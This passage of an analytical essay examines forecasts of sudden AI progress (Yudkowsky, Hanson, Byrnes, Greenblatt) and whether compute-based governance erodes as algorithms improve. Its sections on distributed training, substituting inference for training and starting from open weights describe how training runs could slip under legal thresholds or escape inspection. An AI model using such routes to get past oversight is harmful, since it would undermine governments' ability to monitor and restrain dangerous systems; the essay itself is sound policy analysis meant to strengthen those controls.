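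Yudkowsky also argues from the slowness of evolution. A mutation that improves fitness by a fraction *s* needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, and has only a 2*s* chance of spreading. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations and a 6% chance. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, and human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. He infers that the last step to human intelligence was small, and that it should be easier for engineers, who can plan ahead, than it was for evolution. The arithmetic only partly supports him, because a few hundred thousand generations leave time for several hundred such mutations in sequence and many more in parallel. The limit is therefore compatible with ten insights or with hundreds.

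### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed well placed to get ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, if any small group with deep insight could. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

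Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. A planner could design a better city than New York and build it in a desert, but few people would move there, because New York's advantage is everything it already contains. Likewise, Hanson thought, a powerful mind consists mainly of accumulated knowledge and routines. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees spend their lives learning things humans never learn, yet they don't outperform humans in any branch of science. He attributed this to differences in brain architecture.

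Language models acquire enormous amounts of content, as Hanson expected, but through a general learning method that researchers can describe briefly, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. In their arguments, neither man anticipated the industry that now spends billions of dollars on that method.

In 2011 Hanson gave the basement scenario a low chance but was glad that somebody was working on it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces his later description, in which a small team starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and finds one big innovation in software. Hanson also accepted a version of the scenario for brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software. An emulation is useless until it is finished, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when researchers solved the last scientific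 problem, the first group to succeed could run very many copies at once. Hanson doubted this would happen because he expected cheap computing to arrive last.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revived the basement scenario at a time when, he says, most AI safety researchers laughed at it. He expects someone to discover a new paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, with a learning method powerful enough that the AI would not need to reprogram itself, which earlier versions of the scenario required.

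He sets a demanding standard for AGI. People can start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without help from any other intelligent species, so he argues that an AGI should be able to do the same without help from people. He believes language models will never meet this standard, however much their makers add to them. He does not defend this belief in the essay, and says events will soon show whether it is true.

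The argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes takes it to be a more or less uniform learning system that starts out knowing nothing, made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, so an algorithm that can do these things exists, though nobody yet knows how it works. This is very strong evidence that general intelligence is physically possible. For readers who dispute his account of the cortex, Byrnes rests the point on the brain as a whole.

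Byrnes then argues, as Yudkowsky did, that the algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. This limits the length of the algorithm's description but is weak evidence of how hard it is to find, since the proof of a famous mathematical conjecture may be short and still take a century to discover. Byrnes is aware of this problem. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have come many years earlier. His few counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome has ample room for twenty separate, difficult innovations.

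The next premise is that brains learn differently from language models. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text. If a phrase tends to follow a certain context in its training data, the model will produce it in that context. A person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes is confident that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. Few people would deny this difference, but it is much less certain that it permanently limits language models, and the rest of the essay depends heavily on that limit.

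Byrnes infers from this that the known relationship between compute and performance will not apply to the new paradigm. A 2020 study of scaling laws found different curves for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and for an older kind of network, so a different algorithm can give a different return on compute. But the study compared two existing algorithms, and its results can't be used to predict how far, or in which direction, the curve will shift for an undiscovered one. Byrnes relies on the comparison with the brain for that prediction.

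### One gaming card, or ten H100s

Byrnes guesses that an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person will need something like one consumer gaming card, both to train and to run. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. He has GPT-4 in mind, so that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

These two statements differ slightly. An RTX 5090 at its peak speed would need more than three years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes says in a footnote that a researcher with a single card might have to wait many months, and that in practice he expects people to use about ten H100s and finish in perhaps two weeks. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each chip, that run would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of GPT-4's training compute. His numbers are within a factor of about four of one another, which is close enough for a guess of this kind.

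Such a run would cost under $7,000. Ten chips running for two weeks use 3,360 chip-hours, and Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply a cost of about $2 per chip-hour. The run would also fall below every threshold now in law, and even below the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which are 16 H100s and 10²² FLOP.

The whole argument therefore depends on the estimate, which Byrnes does not defend in the essay. He refers readers to his earlier work on the brain's computing needs and says the guess is based largely on "lots of opinions" about what the brain computes and how.

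### What Byrnes infers for governments

Once researchers have developed the new paradigm and word has spread, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing the location of every giant data centre, and what code each was running, would then help a government only slightly.

He is no more hopeful about controlling the research. He thinks brain-like AGI would come from people who experiment with toy models, post their papers and code online, and may even welcome campaigns against language models. He considers regulation of that activity so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He adds that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the courts struck the restrictions down as unconstitutional. Requiring developers to publish their methods would not help either, since nobody could enforce the rule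 against a small group with a few chips, and publication would bring in more competitors sooner.

Deliberate delay would require one group to be well ahead, keep its algorithms secret and spend its lead on testing. Byrnes thinks the delay might last months, partly because he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. The government measures he favours are modest, such as assuring AI companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

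These conclusions follow if the premise about compute is true, with one qualification. The tens of thousands of actors become possible developers only once the method is known. Before that, the number of possible developers depends on who has the idea, and the first to have it may well work at a company with a very large data centre. Byrnes's critics focus on the separate question of whether that person would need the data centre.

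Byrnes also uses a formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to explain how his forecast differs from other forecasts of very rapid progress. In the formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many who expect language models to improve very rapidly think that the difficulty is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Those automated researchers would need a great deal of hardware. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once the paradigm changes, so that ordinary effort would be enough. Only the first route would necessarily use enough chips and power to be easy to detect.

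### Byrnes's position in 2026

Language models improved a great deal in the year after the essay appeared, but Byrnes changed his wording more than his conclusions. In February 2026, he said their abilities would probably have surprised him if someone had made him predict them. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", because they were clearly still improving in many ways. He still expected that they would never match the brain in some abilities, mainly the open-ended creation of new knowledge, in which each new concept builds on earlier ones for years.

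For that prediction, he usually imagines language models sealed in a data centre for a century without new human data, and doubts that they would develop new fields of knowledge. Nobody can run that experiment, but a smaller one would be easier to check. He thinks that a fast language model with a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practise would still control the robot badly if it had no reinforcement learning (training by reward).

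He also explained why the absence of visible progress does not reassure him. People who judge research by whether it improves language models would overlook progress towards brain-like AGI, just as someone interested only in aeroplanes would overlook a heat tile for a rocket. This is a fair warning to outsiders, but it also means that a lack of evidence for brain-like AGI can never count against it.

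In another piece from the same month, he examined how language models have become more efficient. He argued that, to the extent that a long series of algorithmic improvements explains these gains, the improvements come from the models' reliance on data and compute and would not carry over to a brain-like system. He repeated the point in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, and said in a comment that he stood by the original essay.

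### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to the essay in 2025. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He added that this estimate was not very stable and that he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who disagree with him.

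Greenblatt's 3% does not count a small team that needed six months, although Byrnes's own forecast allows up to two years. It also excludes scenarios in which other groups hold back for a sustained period, for example because governments make them. A successful treaty on compute would create that situation. If the large developers stopped, a small team would have more time to build advanced AI first, and the risk could well be above 3%.

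He thinks a less extreme surprise is more likely, with perhaps a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate its own research. He equates two years of progress with about 400 times more effective compute, but warns that the comparison may break down. A 400-fold reduction in compute would cut the hardware needed for a 100-day training run of Grok 4's size from 145,000 H100s to about 360. Scher and colleagues are already unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips. A regulator therefore has reason to worry about this scenario even if it never involves gaming cards.

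His main disagreement, set out in a reply on the essay's page, is that developers will have a worse version of the new paradigm before they have a good one, and that the worse version will need far more compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He says the core of today's language models would fit in a thirty-page guide, yet it took many years of work to get from that core to the present systems. The brain's algorithm looks more complex to him, and he sees no reason to think it would be developed faster.

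Byrnes and Greenblatt both cite AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess without human examples. Byrnes infers that reaching the level of a skilled human is the hard part and that going far beyond it takes little extra work. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised such a program by two to four standard deviations of human skill, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that slower rate held over the same range, the gain would take close to 40,000 times more compute, and a team that reached skilled human level on one card would need a data centre to go much further. AlphaZero provides real measurements, but they come from board games with perfect rules and instant scores, which limits how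 much either man can infer from them.

In another exchange, a commenter argued that because evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, each component of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. Developers who had found only some of the components should therefore already have a partly working system, though the commenter granted that a single innovation might supply most of the value. Byrnes answered that a component can be useful to an animal without letting an AI do anything language models can't. Someone else observed that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

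Greenblatt also suggested that developers could get useful results early by combining a brain-like method with large amounts of imitation, and that this work would be expensive and easy for others to see. Byrnes doubted this because he thought a reflex for repeating other people's words would make a person learn worse. No experiment has tested either claim, because nobody has the brain-like method.

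Investment is the only historical evidence that Greenblatt quantifies. Under the gradual view, AI was expected to attract enormous sums before it became superhuman, while the basement view implied almost nothing about investment. AI did attract those sums, and he counts this as roughly two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the basement view a probability of one third, and someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure. Greenblatt himself says this is a small change for anyone who started out confident.

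Byrnes has good support for the claim that a compact, undiscovered learning algorithm exists, and some for the claim that compute requirements vary between algorithms. His figure of one gaming card and his belief that language models will fall short are judgements. Greenblatt's 3% is also a judgement, and he generalises from deep learning and the usual course of technology when he expects new capabilities to appear first on large clusters. His expectation is still the better default for a government, because many cases support it and a sudden breakthrough on modest hardware has few precedents. But it offers only limited safety. If a dangerous system appears first in a data centre, officials have a chance to see and restrict it there, but they would then have to expect versions that use less compute and need no data centre.

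## The view that compute controls weaken with time

Many supporters of compute governance expect their proposals to become less effective, because reaching a given capability takes less hardware each year. Chip registers and training thresholds would then fail gradually, even if nobody discovers the brain-like method that Byrnes predicts.

### Why the first version costs the most

The first developer to build a capability rarely knows which parts of its method matter, and can often make up for poor algorithms or data by using more chips. Later developers copy what worked and drop the rest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of image recognition. The cost of training a program to correctly classify 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware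 explains only a small part of that fall.

Other branches of computing have a similar history. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from 1999. The programs solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on 2019 computers, so two decades of better software had improved results roughly as much as two decades of better hardware. But such progress isn't guaranteed. A survey of more than 100 algorithm families found that many had stagnated.

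In AI, later developers can also learn from the pioneer's finished model. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute.

### How long a limit lasts

Suppose that a system with some capability takes C FLOP to train today, and that better algorithms and data divide this requirement by r each year. After t years it takes C/rᵗ FLOP. If a small cluster can perform c FLOP in a reasonable time, the capability comes within its reach when C/rᵗ = c, which gives:

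t = ln(C/c) / ln(r)

For a system on the scale of Grok 4, C is about 5 × 10²⁶. The cluster in this example has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, and runs for 100 days.

1. Sixteen chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, running for 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, perform 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is c.
2. Dividing C by c gives about 9,100, so the requirement has to fall 9,100-fold.
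3. The natural logarithm of 9,100 is 9.1.
4. Dividing 9.1 by ln(3) gives 8.3 years. At a sixfold annual improvement the answer is 5.1 years, and at sixtyfold it is 2.2 years.

The size of the cluster has little effect. A regulator who halved the limit to eight chips would gain seven to eight months at the threefold rate and two months at the sixtyfold rate. Hardware progress has a somewhat larger effect if the small group has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of H100-equivalents. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the 8.3 years fall to 6.3 and the 5.1 years to 4.3.

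These periods are short compared with the time needed to build better controls. Ansari cites estimates that add up to five and a half to eight years before monitoring features built into chips are widely used. At a threefold rate, these features would be ready about when a system like Grok 4 no longer needed a monitored cluster. At a sixfold rate, they would probably be too late for a capability on that scale, but still in time for one that initially needs much more compute.

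### Why estimates of the rate run from 3 to 60

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from another standard collection. They began with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of text it learned from. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as enlarging N and D by a factor that grows exponentially with time, and estimated that growth from the data. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of five and a half to fifteen years in the worked example.

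This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes later work, such as training the model to reason step by step.

Epoch AI researchers published the sixfold estimate in a December 2025 paper. They combined many benchmarks into a single capability score, so their data include some of the gains from later training. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they needed to know how much the score rises with compute alone. They estimated this from twelve models in Meta's Llama families, so their interval is wide, from twofold to fiftyfold.

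The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. He used a more direct method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The average of the slopes, weighted by his own judgement, was about sixtyfold a year, and the median was sixteenfold.

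The individual slopes range from about twofold a year to nearly 30,000-fold. The highest is for a score that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. About a week later, Anthropic released a model that scored in the same range using far less compute, and nobody attributes the difference to a week of research. A critic objected that inefficient early models like Grok 3 were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, and still got 44-fold, with the same median. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the method unreliable. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

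| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Years until the example fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 8.3 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's best guess | 10-fold | 4.0 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.3 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.2 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability someone has already reached. Catch-up includes distillation and reasoning models that use less training compute by computing for longer when they answer. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues avoided most of these complications by studying text prediction, but therefore missed much of the progress that matters in practice.

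All the estimates also share a statistical weakness. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that they are too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if those developers use less. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who helped produce some of the earlier figures, concedes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his own paper estimated. He still thinks growth of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods give at least that rate.

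Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a government worried about a capability that already exists, since anyone trying to reproduce it can learn from the original. A treaty meant to prevent a capability from ever appearing has an advantage, because there would be no finished model to imitate and the compute requirement would probably fall more slowly than Scher's data suggest. But the formula's C would also be a guess, because nobody has built the system yet.

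### Many small sites in place of one large one

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so they send each other far less data. Barnett cites several 2026 papers that develop such methods further, including two from frontier companies and one from a smaller group. One of the frontier-company papers presents Decoupled DiLoCo, a more fault-tolerant version.

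Distributed training does not reduce the total FLOP, so a run above a legal threshold remains above it, but there is no longer a large building to help inspectors find the run. With no loss of efficiency, 18 clusters of 16 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching the European threshold in that time would take about 180 such clusters, and a run of Grok 4's size about 9,000. A government or a criminal group might hide 18 small clusters, but coordinating 9,000 in secret is hard to imagine. Larger sites are more worrying because fewer would be needed. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute, and 29 sites of that size could match Grok 4's run.

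They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips through the supply chain is more promising than searching for secret buildings. They also suggest restricting the connections between sites. For example, 128 chips might communicate quickly with one another but have an outside link just fast enough to send answers to users. If developers could train with less communication, regulators would have to make that link slower.

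Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model in memory. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and the parameters of the largest open models take up around one terabyte. Training a model takes several times more memory than storing its parameters, so a cluster of that size could not train such a model in the ordinary way. Smaller models would still fit, so improvements in efficiency could weaken this limit too.

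### More inference in place of more training

A developer can also give a finished model more time to work on each problem. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, its charts showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute increased about a hundredfold. But Epoch AI has estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute.

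Replacing some training compute with inference compute can put a model outside a law's scope. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would ordinarily take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates with inference. Such a model would fall below the European and American thresholds.

In this case the hardware requirement moves from training to use. Barnett points out that if every dangerous use takes a large cluster, it will tend to happen in places regulators already monitor. But some harmful tasks may need very little compute. Scher mentions an experiment in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 per success. Even a large increase in the inference needed for a task like that would be no obstacle.

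Regulators could try to monitor inference directly. Ansari examined twenty ways to do so and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself.

### Starting from somebody else's model

Training thresholds are also based on the assumption that a developer starts from nothing. A group that downloads an open-weight model benefits from all the compute its original developer used, and needs compute only for further training. In the formula, C becomes the compute needed for that further training, which may already be less than c.

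A law can count the original developer's compute as well, or set a lower limit for additional training, as MIRI's draft does. Both rules are hard to enforce against someone who has a private copy of the model. Safeguards inside the model help little, because further training can remove them.

Pilz and colleagues stress that a company offering a model only through its own servers can still refuse customers or change the safeguards, but it cannot undo publishing the parameters. Publication can therefore spread a capability more in a day than better algorithms would in years. Governments can influence the decision to publish because the companies able to train the most advanced models are few and easy to identify.

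### Efficiency also helps the largest developers

The strength of the case for gradual erosion depends on what the biggest developers do in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect of rising efficiency, which lets more people afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. If an algorithm halves the cost of training today's best model, a small company may be able to afford it, but a large one can use the same algorithm to train something better.

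Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. The large investor reaches a new capability first. By the time the individual can afford it, the investor has moved well ahead. In practice the leaders also increase their spending and keep some of their discoveries secret, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues infer that new dangers will usually appear first at a few large companies, and that supervising those companies addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments can prepare before the capability spreads.

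The leaders lose this advantage where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so additional compute barely improves them and everyone else can catch up. Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only 10²⁰ FLOP. A single RTX 5090 at peak speed could perform that many operations in less than a week.

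A lead also protects the public only if stronger AI can defend against weaker AI. This is plausible in computer security, where an advanced model could find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but less so in biology, where a better protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat worse one helped design. In such cases the relevant measure is how many people have the capability, and the formula still applies.

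The argument also depends on large developers continuing to advance. A treaty like MIRI's would prevent that, and small groups would gradually catch up unless the treaty's limits on research also held.

### Gains that depend on scale

Another reply is that the formula exaggerates how much small clusters benefit. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for other inventions multiplied that by less than ten. They could therefore explain less than a 100-fold gain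 at small scale.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as compute increases. The most important was the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times more compute than a modern transformer to reach the easier of two error targets, and 29 times more to reach the harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and estimated that all the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at that level, or about 2.1-fold a year. Around 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically, came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

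Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers applying a few old inventions to ever larger training runs. A group whose compute stays fixed benefits from each such invention once, and must then wait for a new one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms gave only about a twentyfold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from better chips over the same period.

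This helps less against the cluster in the worked example than it first appears to. Sixteen H100s running for 100 days perform 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than the 2023 level at which the estimated gains were already in the thousands. At 2.1-fold a year, a system like Grok 4 would fit on that cluster after a little over twelve years, compared with 8.3 years at the threefold rate. That delay would be useful, but the cluster uses too much compute to count as small under this finding.

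The largest transformer in the scaling experiments also had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to much larger models requires a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to small changes in the measured slopes. They did not test improvements in data, which a writer in Epoch AI's newsletter suspects are responsible for most recent progress. If he is right, small groups may do better than the experiments imply, because a good dataset is easy to copy. The experiments still give good reason to doubt that a rate of progress measured while compute budgets were growing rapidly will hold for someone whose budget doesn't grow.

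### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat hardware monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter or punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society becomes dependent on AI; geopolitics changes |
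| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms continue to improve; new paradigms or more inference replace training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases an AI that can operate autonomously |

The ratings broadly follow the distinction between decisions, objects and information. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year. Chips are much harder to collect once they have spread to thousands of owners, but officials can still seize them. Once an algorithm is widely known, nobody can withdraw it. Barnett puts the development of a dangerous model in the information group even before anyone releases it, because a country cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

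Several of these pathways also make others worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous when distributed training works well, because their owners can combine them. Better algorithms make the same chips even more dangerous, and may lead directly to a model that no government can contain. A government could therefore lose control through a combination of developments that each seemed manageable.

Barnett says there are no clear "points of no return" that officials could recognise in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what an untrained model will be able to do once trained. The formula can't give a firm date either, because its result ranges from about two years away to more than eight depending on which published rates are used, and C is unknown for any capability that does not yet exist. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options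 open, because clearer evidence may come too late.

This reasoning best supports measures that impose little burden but take years to prepare, such as recording where chips are. It supports burdensome restrictions less well, because an uncertain deadline may also be far away. Barnett largely follows this distinction. The measures he recommends now would prepare governments to halt AI development later, without halting it themselves.

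## Do decisive insights need much compute?

The forecast that Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about depends on how much compute the finished system needs, how much its inventors use before they discover it, and whether somebody could build a low-compute version before anyone has built a high-compute one. A small team with modest hardware can surprise the world only if both amounts are small and the low-compute version can come first. People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another, but the brain's efficiency, for example, is no guide to how hard its design is to find.

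### The brain as an estimate of the finished system

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computing power a machine would need to do everything a brain can do. He gives most weight to estimates based on modeling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, which suggest that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough.

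Carlsmith uses his other methods mainly as checks. One takes the compute needed to approximate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures.

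These figures describe running a brain. To compare them with a training run, one can multiply by the time a person spends learning.

1. A year contains about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a little over thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds.
2. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP.

The ends of Carlsmith's range give very different results. The last column assumes, as before, that each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

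| Brain estimate, FLOP per second | FLOP over about thirty years | Compared with GPT-4's training run | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/2,100 | 3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/21 | 290 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much | 29,000 |

A hobbyist could own the hardware needed at the low end, while the high end would require a site that intelligence agencies could probably find. The middle figure happens to equal the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP implies that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers somewhat stronger than those for higher ones, which slightly supports Byrnes's guess.

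If these estimates are roughly right, physics does not require a human-level system to use as much compute as today's largest training runs. The minimum could be even lower than the estimates, because the most efficient design might not resemble a brain. But all of Carlsmith's estimates assume that someone has the right software, which he thinks may be very hard to create.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. It counts a person's own learning but leaves out what evolution built into the brain. Engineers must find a substitute for evolution's design, and the multiplication doesn't estimate how much compute that search would take. The comparison also ignores memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of all its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step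 instead. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A system that only has to match what a brain can do may need far less memory than a biological simulation, but a gaming card with enough arithmetic speed could still have too little.

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP also covers only one successful attempt. If researchers had to train a hundred such systems to adulthood before one worked, they would use 10²⁶ FLOP. Finding a design that works could therefore require a data centre even if training a single system did not.

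### What past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop new algorithms. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of their time, whose developers published unusually detailed accounts of their training. He traced their methods back through earlier versions of the same models and listed 36 innovations in pre-training. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train every model for that paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

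Many of the totals are very small by today's standards. The times in this table assume one RTX 5090 gaming card at its peak speed.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 12 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts a model's parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 23 hours |
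| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 8 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 34 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so developers could check the result without training a whole model. But some of the nine still needed many chips. For example, the developers of ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across machines, tested it on hardware with the speed of about fifty H100s.

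Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have survived a limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He thinks the real effect would be smaller, because researchers under a limit would run smaller experiments or let their machines run for longer. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

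But experiments are getting more expensive. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and limits at that level might slow research. At the rental price of about $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost roughly $1.4 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that, so a legal limit would be a greater obstacle to it than the price.

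These numbers are a lower bound on the compute the inventors used. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published paper, which leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work it built on, and later tests at larger scale. He also left out innovations that companies kept secret and everything after pre-training. His count gives each innovation equal weight, but a government cares more about the few that change what AI can do. The count doesn't show how many of those a limit that excluded half the list would have stopped, but the limit would have allowed the transformer.

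### Ideas that look modest in small tests

An inventor also has to recognise that an idea is important. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with scale. They estimate that the switch was worth as much as a 77-fold increase in compute at the scale of 2017, and that by 2023 an early form of the transformer was worth a 352-fold increase. They infer that an improvement of this kind can look modest in a small test, and that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A group limited to small experiments would discard such methods.

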